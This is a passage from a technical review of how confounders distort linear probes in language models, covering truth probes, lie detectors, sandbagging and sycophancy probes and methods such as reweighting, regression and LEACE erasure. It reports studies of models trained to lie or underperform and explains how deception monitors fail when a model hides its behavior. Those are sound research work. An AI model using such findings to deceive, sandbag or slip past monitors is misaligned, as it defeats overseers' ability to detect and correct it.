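These results may understate what the probes can do on an ordinary model. The section sign appeared in nearly all answers to MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, but in only 5 percent of answers to HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The sign therefore seems to indicate that a prompt looks like an exam question more than that it is a safety test, and a probe for awareness of safety testing would not predict it.

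### Truth and negation

Marks and Tegmark checked their truth probes against text probability, as the first section described. Negation is another nuisance attribute, and one that can turn a probe upside down. A model due to Bürger and colleagues, which *Social Priors* (2026) uses to fit a truth probe, shows how. It writes the activation for a statement as

$$h = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

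where $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ encodes truth in general. The vector $t_P$ encodes something that goes with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. The difference of means between true and false is $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. A probe built from affirmative statements therefore separates true from false negated statements by an amount proportional to

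$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$$

If $t_P$ is the longer vector, this is negative, and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports both cases within Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 on, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on new statements of that kind. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both kinds. The vectors changed accordingly. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ about 10 percent. At layer 12 they were about equal, and in later layers $t_G$ dominated. Early layers may only encode that Paris and France are associated, which makes the plain statement true and the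 negated one false.

This may partly explain an older disagreement. Levinstein and Herrmann reported that truth probes fail on negated statements, while *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggested that success depends more on the language model than on the probe. Poulis and colleagues found that success depended on the layer within a single model.

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$ from the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark had already found that adding opposite statements to the training data improved generalization. *Social Priors* fitted $t_G$ in Qwen3-32B on statements about cities, Spanish translations and the negations of both. The resulting probe had an AUROC of 1.0 within the affirmative statements and within the negated ones, so sentence polarity does not explain what it reads. In 15 other models, it scored between 0.94 and 1.00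 on 200 new statements without refitting.

It is harder to rule out that truth probes read widely held belief instead of truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers some evidence against this, because a direction that separated falsehoods believed in a past era from falsehoods that people then also rejected was nearly orthogonal to the truth direction. That result concerns past beliefs, so it is little help in determining whether the probes track what most people believe now. The paper also lists coherence and likelihood as properties its truth probes might be tracking.

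Natural text contains further cues. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes earlier truth probes whose scores also correlated with sentence length and word frequency. To remove such cues, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) trained models on text about an artificial world in which each subject has one correct attribute. Each text states attributes for two subjects, and the second statement is more likely to be false if the first is, so working out whether the first is true helps to predict the second. True and false texts still became linearly separable in the activations. A network can therefore develop a linear code for truth without cues from style or topic, although a probe trained on natural text may find something else.

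### Lies, instructions and personas

Lie detectors face an additional problem because researchers often obtain lies by telling the model to lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as someone who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most existing probes separated true answers from false ones reasonably well, with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.94 in Llama 3.3 70B. But the system prompt alone separated them perfectly. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same persona prompt, so that only the answer differed.

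They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with a suspected confounder. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more probable. In the belief test, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief but is not instructed to state it. In the compliance test, the prompt might request the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, so that "(13)" is correct but breaks the instruction and "[11]" is wrong but follows it. A probe that reads compliance will rate "[11]" as more truthful. The results below are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, for four of the existing probes and one new one.

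| Training data of the probe | Same persona | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Paired honest and dishonest replies | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

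Every existing probe but one scored below chance on the compliance test, and the exception scored 0 on the belief test. The probe trained on paired replies did worst on compliance, even though its dataset of nearly 130,000 responses was by far the largest. More data of the same kind did not help, as one would expect if compliance and honesty occur together throughout the dataset.

The last row is the new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Its training data include questions where the system prompt tells the model to give a wrong answer, so that a true answer is both non-compliant and improbable. Its perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are therefore unsurprising. Its 0.976 on personas is better evidence because the training data contained no such personas. However, a probe can pass all three tests and still fail elsewhere. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect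 on all three but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt, so some other confounder must have affected it.

In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested deception probes on entirely honest texts that kept surface features common in deception data. The probes often flagged these texts as deceptive. The researchers suspect the probes were responding to features such as high-stakes vocabulary, villainous characters, role-play and negative sentiment.

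A confounded probe can also make a model appear to have hidden the truth when it has not. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game in which the prompt states a secret bit and the model should report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. In conversations with an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be measuring either. In conversations with a rival, they are always opposite, so if the probe's AUROC for the true bit is $a$, its AUROC for the prescribed answer must be $1 - a$.

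Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards for playing the game well, until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on ally conversations then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, a bit stated in the prompt, when tested on rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the information. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labeled ones from rival conversations, so separating the truth from what the model said may not account for the whole improvement. The probe may also be reading a stored copy of the bit from the prompt.

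### Telling words, sentence length and image backgrounds

In many monitoring studies, the text reveals the behavior the probe is meant to detect. A system prompt may tell the model to underperform on purpose, or the model may say in its written reasoning that it will. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* filtered out such passages in three settings (deliberate underperformance, flattery of the user, and bias), and the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Results were similar for models trained to show the behavior without stating it, with an AUROC of 0.51 for deliberate underperformance (0.89 on unfiltered text) and 0.58 for bias (0.74 on unfiltered text). A probe that needs such passages may still be useful, but it adds little to reading the text, and it fails when a model conceals what it is doing.

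A confound can inflate a probe's results without accounting for all of them, as sentence length did in *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026). The paper used probes on sentence embeddings, vectors that summarize whole sentences, to predict how many separate claims a sentence contains. Longer sentences contain more claims, and token count alone gave a correlation of 0.81, better than two of the three probes. After the researchers controlled for length, the probes still had correlations of 0.40 to 0.49, while those of rule-based measures from psycholinguistics fell to zero or below.

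The problem is easier to see in image classifiers, because one can look at what a probe responds to. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object in ResNet50, a standard image network. For each object, they also trained a second probe, using as positive examples only images that the first probe had wrongly labeled as containing the object. The positive examples for "horse", for instance, contained no horses but may have included many images of pasture. On average, the second probes classified the real objects with 74 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for the normal probes. The average cosine similarity between the directions of the two probes was 0.62.

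In visualizations, normal probes for cars responded to road, probes for horses to grass, and probes for buildings to the upper corners of the picture, where there is often sky. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, accuracy fell from 83 to 55 percent for logistic regression and from 80 to 54 percent for the difference of means, with chance at 50 percent. Some of this drop could be because the pasted images look odd. But on the same images, probes that learned from outlines of the objects fell only from 63 to 59 percent, which made them the most accurate even though they had been the least accurate on ordinary photographs.

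## When two attributes covary, which one does the probe learn?

Researchers found most of the confounders in the previous section because they already suspected them. They can also create confounding on purpose by choosing how often two attributes occur together in the training texts, then test the probe on texts where the attributes are uncorrelated. One early team trained a probe to predict people's professions from biographies in which gender and profession always matched. *SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* recounts that this probe was 63 percent accurate on biographies without the correlation, while a probe trained on such biographies reached 93 percent.

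A probe can use a correlated attribute even when the target concept's own features are enough to classify every example correctly. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves this for max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. (Logistic regression approaches the same boundary when a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly.) If the nuisance attribute matches the label for the examples nearest the boundary, giving it some weight moves those examples further away, so the classifier uses it. The proof does not establish how much weight the nuisance attribute gets, or which of two equally predictive attributes dominates.

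### Contests between perfectly correlated attributes

In a 2026 study of what they call *feature strength*, researchers trained classifiers on texts in which two attributes always occurred together. For example, one class might contain only Spanish code and the other only English prose, so either language or the presence of code would be enough to separate the classes perfectly. They then tested the classifier on the two missing combinations, Spanish prose and English code, to see which attribute it followed.

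The study covered 37 attributes, from leetspeak (spelling that replaces letters with digits) to emotional tone, lying and sycophancy. It used the 663 pairs for which all four combinations of the two attributes could be built. Each pair allows two training sets, because the attributes can be matched in two ways. For example, Spanish can go with either code or prose. This gives 1,326 contests between attributes. A language model wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes, and a second model checked the labels. The main probe was a linear probe on Qwen3-1.7B activations, averaged over the whole passage.

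The result of a contest is the average log-odds with which the classifier sides with attribute $A$ over attribute $B$ on the two missing combinations. The researchers modeled it as a difference between two ratings:

$$D(A,B) \approx s_A - s_B$$

Chess ratings work similarly. Each player has one number, and the expected result depends on the gap between the two players' numbers. To test this rating model, the researchers fitted the ratings without one pair of attributes and predicted that pair's winner. They were right 96.5 percent of the time for probes and 92.4 percent of the time when they fine-tuned the whole network on the same task. On a sample of 100 pairs, the probe ratings also ranked the attributes almost identically in four other models with up to 32 billion parameters.

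Leetspeak and language, which affect every part of a passage, were among the strongest attributes. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest, and all but harmfulness stayed near the bottom at every layer. Safety researchers want probes to detect concepts like these. If the lies in a training set also differ from the true statements in tone, a probe may well learn tone rather than lying.

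Across all the attributes whose intensity the researchers could raise, intensifying the weaker of two covarying attributes changed which one the probe learned in only one of 663 cases. Even blatant lies, such as a claim that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides, hardly helped. Describing the intended attribute in the prompt also had little effect on the probe, although it usually moved the fine-tuned network toward that attribute.

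### Why the larger difference wins

The simple additive model from the second section explains much of this. Perfect correlation means $\rho = 1$, so the difference of means is $r = a_T + a_N$. A text with only the target then outscores a text with only the nuisance by

$$r \cdot (a_T - a_N) = \lVert a_T \rVert^2 - \lVert a_N \rVert^2$$

The probe learns the attribute with the longer vector. For the same algebraic reason, some truth probes ranked false negated statements above true ones. The feature-strength researchers gave a similar derivation and found that an attribute's strength for the probe depended mostly on how far it moved the average activation. Averaging over a passage could dilute a lie told in one sentence, but this can't fully explain why lying was a weak attribute, because it remained weak when every sentence was false.

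The training data cannot show which attribute is the "right" one because, as Joshi and colleagues noted, the two always vary together. The choice of probe determines which one is learned, in effect by assuming that the larger difference is the one that matters.

The researchers think at least one of their conclusions is more likely than not wrong, though they put the chance that the overall story is correct at about 80 percent. AI systems ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers worry most about the generated passages, which they only spot-checked, although they found that passage length, topic and layout predicted the winners little better than chance. The pairwise ratings also did not extend straightforwardly to six correlated attributes at once, which matters because collected texts usually differ in many ways together.

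### Probes trained on partial correlations

In real collections of text, two attributes that covary usually disagree in some of the texts. Klein trained probes on texts in which the target attribute and a nuisance attribute agreed 50, 70 or 90 percent of the time, then edited test texts to change only the nuisance. For restaurant reviews, the target was sentiment about the service and the nuisance was sentiment about the food. For biographies, the target was whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance was gender. For product reviews, the target was whether the review was negative, and the nuisance was either negation or first-person writing, each tested separately.

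Sensitivity to the nuisance is the average change in the probe's score $s$ when an edit turns a text $x$ into $x'$, divided by the average gap between the two target classes:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\left[s(x') - s(x)\right]}{\bar{s}_{T=1} - \bar{s}_{T=0}}$$

The numerator is positive when the score moves in the direction expected from the training correlation. Klein computes the denominator on texts where the target and nuisance are uncorrelated, so that the nuisance does not inflate it. A ratio of 0 means the edits cause no net shift, and a ratio of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target class.

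For each setting and model, Klein compared 70 probes that varied in layer, method and amount of regularization. The table gives sensitivities for Qwen2.5-7B with 90 percent agreement in training. The second column covers only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01. The last two columns give the average sensitivity of the probe that each selection rule picked.

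| Target / nuisance | Equally accurate probes | Picked for highest AUROC | Picked on conflicting texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Occupation / gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Negative review / first person | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Negative review / negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Rewriting what a review says about the food moved the scores of some of the most accurate "service" probes most of the way to the other service class. Accuracy did not reliably predict which probes did this. Among reasonably accurate probes, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings and models. Checking that a probe responds to its target did not identify them either. The most accurate service probes all responded almost fully, or more than fully, to edits of the service sentiment, but their sensitivity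 to food ranged from about zero to 0.89.

The two product-review settings separate the effect of the training data from the effect of a natural association between attributes. Of the two nuisance attributes, first-person writing and negation, only negation is naturally associated with negative opinions. Yet with 90 percent agreement in training, Klein found a typical sensitivity of 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person writing and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. A nuisance attribute with no natural link to the concept can therefore contaminate a probe at least as much as one with such a link.

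With 50 percent agreement, most of the directional effect disappeared. Sensitivities for the most accurate probes fell to within 0.08 of zero in the occupation and product-review settings, and to between 0.02 and 0.28 for service in Qwen. Individual edits to the food sentiment still typically moved the service score by a quarter of the gap between classes, compared with 0.06 of that gap for placebo edits that replaced neutral words with synonyms. These shifts went in both directions, so they largely canceled out in the average. The food and service directions also overlap strongly, with cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.83, and balanced data cannot remove that overlap.

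Agreement of 70 percent gave intermediate results, from 0.15 to 0.54 for service in Qwen and at most 0.14 in the other settings. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with sentences generated from a grammar. Their probes' performance was steady until the correlation between two concepts reached 0.5, then got worse. For two balanced binary attributes, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 75 percent agreement.

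### Choosing a probe on conflicting texts

The selection rule used for the last column of the table picks the probe with the highest AUROC on development texts where the target and nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and criticize the food. Kumar and colleagues earlier proposed a related score, which compares a classifier's accuracy on such minority cases with that of a classifier trained without the correlation. Both methods require labels for the nuisance but no edited texts.

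The conflict rule lowered sensitivity in the settings where the usual choice was contaminated, and it reduced average AUROC by at most 0.012. An alternative rule, which selects for the least dependence on the nuisance within each target class, was less reliable and slightly raised sensitivity to negation. When Klein added probes trained after projecting out the nuisance directions, the conflict rule always selected one of them. Sensitivity in Qwen then fell to 0.34 for service and to 0.07 or less in the other three settings.

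Testing a probe on texts where the two attributes conflict can reveal failures that don't show in its overall AUROC. In Qwen, the most accurate service probes had an AUROC of around 0.96 on texts with the training correlation but only 0.44 to 0.69 on conflicting ones. Klein trained toxicity probes on comments where toxicity usually went with a mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people. More often than not, the most accurate probes scored harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither. But a high AUROC on conflicting texts doesn't by itself show that a probe learned the intended attribute, because a probe that reads only the nuisance attribute, with its sign reversed, would score perfectly.

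The exact sensitivities for service are uncertain because only 86 of the 210 food edits passed both language models' checks for other changes. Including all 210 raises the range for Qwen's most accurate probes from 0.46–0.89 to 0.61–1.15. The ranking of the probes changes much less, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the individual values. In the negation setting, two further language models judged that 12 to 22 percent of the accepted edits had changed the opinion or a fact, or had broken the text.

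### Why the estimator matters

Equally accurate probes can differ so much partly because they combine the same information in different ways. Marks and Tegmark used a second version of the difference of means for test data from the same source as the training data. It multiplies the difference by the inverse of $\Sigma$, the covariance of the activations within each class:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

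Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical classifier, gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot.

Take the additive model again, with perpendicular vectors of length one, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and $\rho = 0.9$. The uncorrected difference of means is $a_T + 0.8a_N$, as derived in the second section. Within each class, the nuisance is present in either 90 or 10 percent of texts, so it adds a variance of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ along $a_N$. The correction divides each part by the variance in its own direction:

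$$w = \frac{a_T}{\sigma^2} + \frac{0.8\,a_N}{\sigma^2 + 0.09}$$

Relative to the target, the nuisance therefore has a weight of

$$\frac{0.8\,\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 0.09}$$

This weight is 0.08 when $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ and 0.73 when $\sigma^2 = 1$, while the difference of means gives 0.8 in both cases. The vectors are perpendicular and equally long, so these weights are also the sensitivities in Klein's sense.

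When there is little noise, the target direction alone identifies the concept almost perfectly. At $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ with Gaussian noise, both probes have an AUROC above 0.998, though one is ten times as sensitive to the nuisance as the other. When there is a lot of noise, the nuisance is useful evidence about the target, so a correction optimized for accuracy removes little of it.

The correction also greatly reduces the effect of the nuisance vector's length. If $a_N$ is three times as long and $\sigma^2$ is still 0.01, the sensitivity of the difference of means rises from 0.8 to 7.2, while that of the corrected probe rises only from 0.08 to 0.09. At $\rho = 1$ the correction no longer helps, because the nuisance doesn't vary within a class. It therefore adds nothing to the covariance, and the two estimators give the same direction.

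Logistic regression can behave like either one, depending on how heavily it penalizes large weights. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters et al., 2026) shows that the usual penalty favors attributes with high variance, because using a direction in which the activations vary little takes a larger weight, which is penalized more. *Whitening* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, which removes this preference. In the case Holstege and colleagues analyzed mathematically, the whitened classifier points in the same direction as the covariance-corrected difference of means.

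Holstege and colleagues also tested whitening on standard image and text benchmarks. In Waterbirds, a set of photographs where the type of bird usually matches the background, whitening raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points. It made no clear difference in MultiNLI, a text benchmark where contradictions between sentences tend to contain negation words. They suggest that negation may not be a high-variance attribute there, in which case removing a preference for high variance would not help.

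Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) seem to disagree in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They found that linear classifiers favored the more amplified of two attributes only slightly more than the most accurate possible classifier does. But that classifier itself uses a correlated attribute, and they had 3,200 training examples in only 100 dimensions. In a simulation by Holstege and colleagues with 1,000 examples, ordinary logistic regression got worse as they added dimensions of noise, because it could classify most examples by the nuisance attribute and memorize the exceptions. Probing studies often have more dimensions than texts, so they are probably closer to this simulation.

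The choice of estimator sometimes matters very little. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.99 between logistic regression and difference-of-means directions for compassion in two models. For honesty in Qwen, where the two classes overlapped more, the average was 0.80. In the worked example, by contrast, more noise brings the corrected and uncorrected directions closer together, so the example is not a reliable guide to when the methods will diverge on real activations. It is safer to compute directions with several methods. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses the difference of means, its corrected version and logistic regression, and also trains a classifier on surface features of the prompts. The corrected probe peaked at 0.97, 17 points above the surface-feature classifier.

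### Combining the two experiments

Both experiments support the view that a probe's training data can determine what it reads, even when its accuracy looks excellent, but they measure different things. The feature-strength study tests which of two attributes wins when they are perfectly correlated, using generated passages and one heavily regularized type of probe that behaves much like a difference of means. Klein measures how much of the nuisance remains when the correlation is partial, using mostly real texts and many kinds of probe. In the additive model, the target wins whenever the sensitivity is below 1, so a service probe with a sensitivity of 0.83 would count as having learned the target despite its strong response to food.

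The two designs can be compared by their counterexamples, the training texts in which the two attributes disagree. Klein trained each probe on 2,000 texts, so even when the target and nuisance agreed 90 percent of the time, about 200 texts were counterexamples. In some experiments, the feature-strength researchers added counterexamples and found that their number mattered more than their share of the data. When they added one of the two missing combinations, labeled by the weaker attribute, the classifier also learned to follow that attribute on the other combination in 69 percent of pairs. Most of the failures involved safety-related behaviors such as lying. Klein did not test lying, so it is unclear whether a few hundred counterexamples would be enough to train a lie detector that ignores tone.

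## Can a confounder be removed after the data are collected?

Counterexamples also determine how well researchers can correct for a confounder after collecting their data. They can match or reweight the texts they compare, or change the activations by regression or erasure. All of these methods require labels for the nuisance attribute and enough counterexamples to distinguish it from the attribute being studied.

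### Matching and reweighting

Matching, which neuroscientists call counterbalancing, discards texts until the nuisance attribute is equally common in both classes. Suppose that half of 1,000 texts have the target concept, and that the nuisance attribute appears in 90 percent of those texts and 10 percent of the rest. Then 450 texts have both attributes, 450 have neither, 50 have only the target, and 50 have only the nuisance attribute. Keeping 50 of each kind leaves 200 texts.

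Reweighting keeps all 1,000 texts but counts the rare combinations more heavily. Each text gets the weight $1/P(T \mid N)$, where $P(T \mid N)$ is the share of texts with the same nuisance value that also have the same class label. The weight is 1/0.9 for the common combinations and 1/0.1 for the rare ones. After weighting, the nuisance no longer predicts the concept, so in the additive model the difference of means is exactly $a_T$. If the noise is equal in every text, $n$ weighted texts give about as precise an estimate as $4\rho(1-\rho)n$ balanced ones. The 1,000 weighted texts are therefore equivalent to about 360 balanced texts at $\rho = 0.9$ and about 40 at $\rho = 0.99$.

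Both methods correct only for attributes that someone has measured. Devbunova matched prompts on length, for example, and the usual probe still detected their format. The rare texts also carry half the total weight, so if they are unusual in some other way, such as all coming from one website, the direction will reflect that too.

Researchers who decode brain scans faced these problems years earlier. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) used scans of 217 people to predict whether each was a man or a woman. They wanted to exclude the contribution of brain size, which correlated with gender at about 0.6. Matching on brain size cut the sample to 117 or 131 people, depending on the type of scan. Accuracy often rose after matching, although they had expected it to fall.

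Simulations by Snoek and colleagues suggest that matching can raise accuracy because it tends to discard the cases that are hard to classify. In one simulated dataset, which they chose because the effect was large, the classifier misclassified about 75 percent of the discarded cases and 20 percent of the others, and matching raised accuracy from 0.589 to 0.801. They conclude that discarding cases is not an appropriate way to control for confounds. That seems too broad when the goal is to find a direction less affected by the confounder rather than to measure accuracy, but accuracy on a matched subset clearly shouldn't be treated as accuracy on the full dataset.

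Discarding cases can also hide a real effect. Rane, de Man and colleagues (2022) had to control for sex and recruitment site in *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*. Matching removed roughly 100 to 250 people from the training data, and the prediction of binge drinking was no longer statistically significant. They preferred to duplicate people from the underrepresented groups, a crude form of reweighting, and did so only in the training data.

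Even a balanced dataset can produce unbalanced training sets. Suppose condition A comes first in half of an experiment's runs and condition B comes first in the other half. If a researcher tests on one run where A came first, B comes first in most of the training runs. A classifier that picks up the order of the trials will then be wrong about the test run. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) demonstrated this with real brain data, where accuracy fell significantly below chance. Training on equal numbers of both kinds of run removed the problem.

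### Regressing the confounder out

Regression keeps every text and changes the activations. It predicts each coordinate of the activation from the nuisance attribute and keeps what is left over:

$$h_{\text{res}} = h - \hat{h}(N)$$

For an attribute with two values, $\hat{h}(N)$ is the average activation of the texts with value $N$. The method also works for continuous attributes such as length if the regression has the right form.

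Accuracy can depend on which texts the regression is fitted to. Cross-validation splits a dataset into parts, called folds, and tests the classifier on each fold after training it on the others. When Snoek and colleagues fitted the regression to the whole dataset before splitting it, accuracy sometimes fell below chance. In a simulation where the 1,000 features were pure noise and the confounder was identical to the label, the classifier got every case wrong.

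This happens because the regression makes the two class averages equal across the whole dataset. If one class has a slightly higher average in the training folds, it must have a lower one in the test fold. A classifier that learns the difference will get the test cases wrong. Fitting the regression on the training folds alone, then applying it to the test fold, brought accuracy on noise back to chance. On the real scans, accuracy fell after this correction but stayed above chance.

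In *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, More, Eickhoff and colleagues (2021) compared confound regression inside each cross-validation fold with regression on the whole dataset, training on 377 people and testing on 54 new ones. Regression inside each fold gave estimates closer to the performance on the new people, while whole-dataset regression gave estimates close to chance. Applied work has since adopted regression inside each fold, and *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* describes it as best practice.

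Following the rule doesn't guarantee that the confounder is gone. Rane and colleagues found that nonlinear classifiers could in some cases still detect sex or site after regression. Regression can even add information about the confounder to the features. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) tested an extreme case in which the confounder was the target itself, whether a bank's customers would take out a term deposit. Regressing it out should have made prediction harder, but the AUROC of a small decision tree rose from 0.75 to 0.98. When they first shuffled the features to remove any information about the target, regression raised the AUROC from 0.48 to 0.99.

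Suppose a feature has only whole-number values, with an average of 3.2 in one group and 3.6 in the other. After each group's average is subtracted, values such as −0.2 and 0.8 occur only in the first group, and −0.6 and 0.4 only in the second. A decision tree can use these differences to tell the groups apart. Logistic regression mostly can't, and its performance fell as expected. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* attributes a small rise in accuracy after removing sex, age and education to the same kind of leakage. Linear probes should be fairly safe from it, but nonlinear probes trained on residuals may not be.

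### Erasing a direction

Regression needs the nuisance label of every text it corrects. Erasure uses labels once, to find what to remove, and then applies the same transformation to any new activation. *LEACE* (2023), whose name stands for least-squares concept erasure, proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at an attribute exactly when the average activation is the same for each of its values. It then derives the smallest change that achieves this:

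$$x' = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - E[x])$$

As in the previous section, $W$ whitens the activations. $P$ projects onto the direction that covaries with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that the ablation formula from the first section is a special case of this one, for activations that average zero and already vary equally and independently in every direction. If the labels are available for every text, the optimal erasure is the residual from regressing the activations on the labels, plus a constant.

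The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If a coordinate is always 0 in texts without the nuisance, and either −1 or 1 equally often in texts with it, the averages are equal and a linear probe cannot detect the nuisance, but squaring the coordinate identifies it every time. A linear probe that scores at chance on the data used to fit the erasure is also no evidence of success, because the method guarantees that result.

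A subtler problem arises even when everything is linear. Erasing the nuisance across the whole dataset makes its two groups have the same average score $s$ on any linear probe. In the additive model, the difference between those averages is

$$s(a_N) + (2\rho - 1)\,s(a_T) = 0$$

where $s(a_N)$ and $s(a_T)$ are the changes in score from adding the nuisance or the target to a text. It follows that $s(a_N) = -(2\rho-1)\,s(a_T)$. At $\rho = 0.9$, adding the nuisance now *lowers* the score by 0.8 times as much as adding the target raises it. In the second section's example, the uncorrected difference of means had a sensitivity of +0.8, so erasure has reversed the contamination without making it any smaller. Regression on the nuisance alone has the same effect. Both methods remove the average difference between texts with and without the nuisance, and part of that difference comes from the target.

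He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a more general version. Suppose that an eraser makes the nuisance undetectable to linear probes within each target class, so that all texts with the target average $m_1$ and all texts without it average $m_0$. If a share $\pi_1$ of the texts with the nuisance have the target, and a share $\pi_0$ of those without it, then the averages of the two nuisance groups still differ by

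$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(m_1 - m_0)$$

When a nuisance attribute is correlated with the target, an eraser can't remove the nuisance's linear signal both overall and within each target class without also removing the target's linear signal.

They tested this on chest X-rays, where the target was a collapsed lung and the nuisance was a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat one. After standard LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though a probe for the tube did worse overall than a guess from the diagnosis alone. Their modified version removes the average differences within each diagnosis, and it recovered most of the accuracy lost with standard LEACE. The modified version is usually better for a probing study, because the aim is to keep the score from changing with the nuisance when the target stays the same. Klein's nuisance-erased probes were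 less sensitive to the nuisance than the others, which shows that projection can help in practice.

### Three kinds of reasoning from three datasets

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three benchmarks. They treated each benchmark as one kind of reasoning: LogiQA 2.0 as deduction (applying rules), ARC-Challenge as induction (generalizing from patterns), and αNLI as abduction (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe distinguished the three kinds with 100 percent accuracy. After they regressed source dataset, number of answer options and response length out of the activations, accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, with chance at 33.3 percent. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

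That may be true, but the regression would have produced the same result if it were false. Every deductive problem came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI, so source and kind of reasoning are the same variable under two names. Write the activation for problem $i$ of kind $k$ as

$$h_i = \mu_k + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average for that kind. A regression on source predicts $\mu_k$ and leaves little except $\varepsilon_i$. It does so whether the averages differ because of vocabulary, because of layout, or because the network really does process deduction differently. If a network had a unit that switched on only for deduction, the regression would remove that signal as well.

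Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that regressing out source may remove real signal, and they leave a regression on only option count and response length to future work. That regression wouldn't settle the question either. The probe remained nearly perfect when they compared only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four answer options. Matching on option count left every other difference between the two benchmarks in place, and regressing out option count would do the same.

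Adjusting for response length is questionable because length is partly a consequence of the activations, which come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. If a distinct way of reasoning led to longer answers, adjusting for length would remove some of the evidence for it.

Sahoo and colleagues also report an accuracy of 33.3 percent for a classifier trained only on the number of answer options, which appears to be wrong. The αNLI problems have two options and the others have four, so a classifier could label all 250 two-option problems as abductive and all 500 four-option problems as deductive, and get 500 of 750 right, or 66.7 percent. One would expect 33.3 percent if the variable had the same value for every problem, so there may be a coding error. This does not affect the residual result, because a problem's source already determines its number of options.

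In a further analysis that doesn't depend on the regression, the researchers compared the model's written solutions with descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning. The closest description was the intended one in 42.5 percent of cases, which they take as a sign that the model mostly uses one strategy. With several hundred solutions, though, 42.5 percent is too far above the 33.3 percent expected from random matching to be due to chance. The excess could reflect either different reasoning or different subject matter, so the confounder remains.

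### When the label and the confounder coincide

The obstacle in that study would have stopped any of the methods above. To separate a concept from a nuisance attribute, researchers need to compare texts that differ in the concept and share the same nuisance value $n$:

$$E[h \mid T=1, N=n] - E[h \mid T=0, N=n]$$

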